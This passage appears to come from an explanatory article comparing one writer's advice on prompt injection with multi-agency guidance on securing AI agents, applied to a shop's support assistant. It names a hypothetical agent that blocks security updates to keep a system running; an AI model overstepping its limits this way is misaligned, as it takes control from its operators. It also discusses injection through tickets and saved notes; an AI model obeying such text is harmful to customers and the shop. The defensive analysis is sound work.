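| Add outside controls | Concentrate on ordinary software that limits actions | Combine many layers, including filters, permission checks and human approval |
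| Redesign | Consider designs such as CaMeL | Give reading, coordination and action to separate agents |
| Monitor | Log the model's input, output and tool calls | Monitor continuously, including changes to identities and permissions |
| Withdraw | Reconsider using a language model if the remaining risk is intolerable | Use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and consider alternatives |

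The rule about privileges, which David C takes from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is easy to apply to tickets. While handling a customer's ticket, the assistant may do only what that customer could do, such as look up their own orders. Applying the rule to saved notes is harder because the shop has to know whose words led to each note.

The documents differ most on which agents a company should use. David C asks whether a particular system can tolerate the risk that remains after its protections are in place. The six agencies advise organisations in general to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken strictly, their advice would rule out the support assistant, because it reads customers' names and addresses. David C's approach might allow it if the order and mail tools were limited to the customer who wrote the ticket.

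A strict limit to low-risk work is hard to reconcile with the agencies' other recommendations. They also call for human approval of high-impact actions and temporary credentials for privileged ones, which would rarely be necessary if agents did only low-risk work. The limit could instead be a starting point, since the agencies also advise companies to increase an agent's access and independence gradually. If an older agent has had broad access from its first day, following this advice would mean reducing its access now and restoring it only as tests and experience justify.

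They also differ in emphasis on filters. David C warns against blocking known malicious phrases and against products that claim to stop prompt injection. The agencies recommend filters as one layer among several and say that such controls can "partially mitigate" common risks. These positions are compatible, but the agencies' guidance lists more than 100 recommended practices without ranking them, so a company could misuse it by adopting only the easiest. David C gives a business with little money for security a clearer priority, which is to limit what the agent can do.

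David C writes only about prompt injection, while the agencies' guidance also covers stolen credentials, compromised tools and agents that pursue a goal in harmful ways. In one example, an agent blocks security updates because its goal is to keep a system running. Lowering the agent's privileges to those of an outside author would not prevent this if the instruction came from the company itself.

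Neither document reports an experiment, and the scenarios in the guidance are hypothetical. The support for their advice therefore varies:

- **Removing a capability** needs little experimental support, because an agent cannot misuse access it doesn't have. The uncertain part is how much useful work the company loses.
- **Outside controls and redesign** have support from the tests of systems such as Progent and CaMeL. Those tests also found large losses of utility in some cases, and few of them used attackers who adapted.
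- **Monitoring** has a sound rationale, but neither document gives a detection rate.
- **The limit to low-risk tasks** is a cautious judgement. It would certainly reduce the possible harm, but nobody has shown that this is the right place to draw the line.

For the shop, an outside control is a simple choice for protecting the courier's address, because a staff-only setting blocks the attack and barely affects the assistant's work. Access to every customer's orders calls for removing a capability. If the shop wants the assistant to decide refunds from whatever customers write, no control in either document would ensure that customers' claims are true, so an employee should probably keep making that decision.

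The agencies recommend keeping a register of approved agents and their keys, and denying access to anything not on it. When the shop retires an agent, it should switch off the program and remove the agent from the register so that nobody can use its old credentials.

A company that withdraws an agent has alternatives to doing all the work by hand. The agencies suggest considering other solutions for repetitive work, including reducing or eliminating low-value tasks. If most of the shop's tickets ask when an order will arrive, a page that shows signed-in customers their delivery dates could replace much of the assistant's work. The page would not need a language model, so it would not be exposed to prompt injection.
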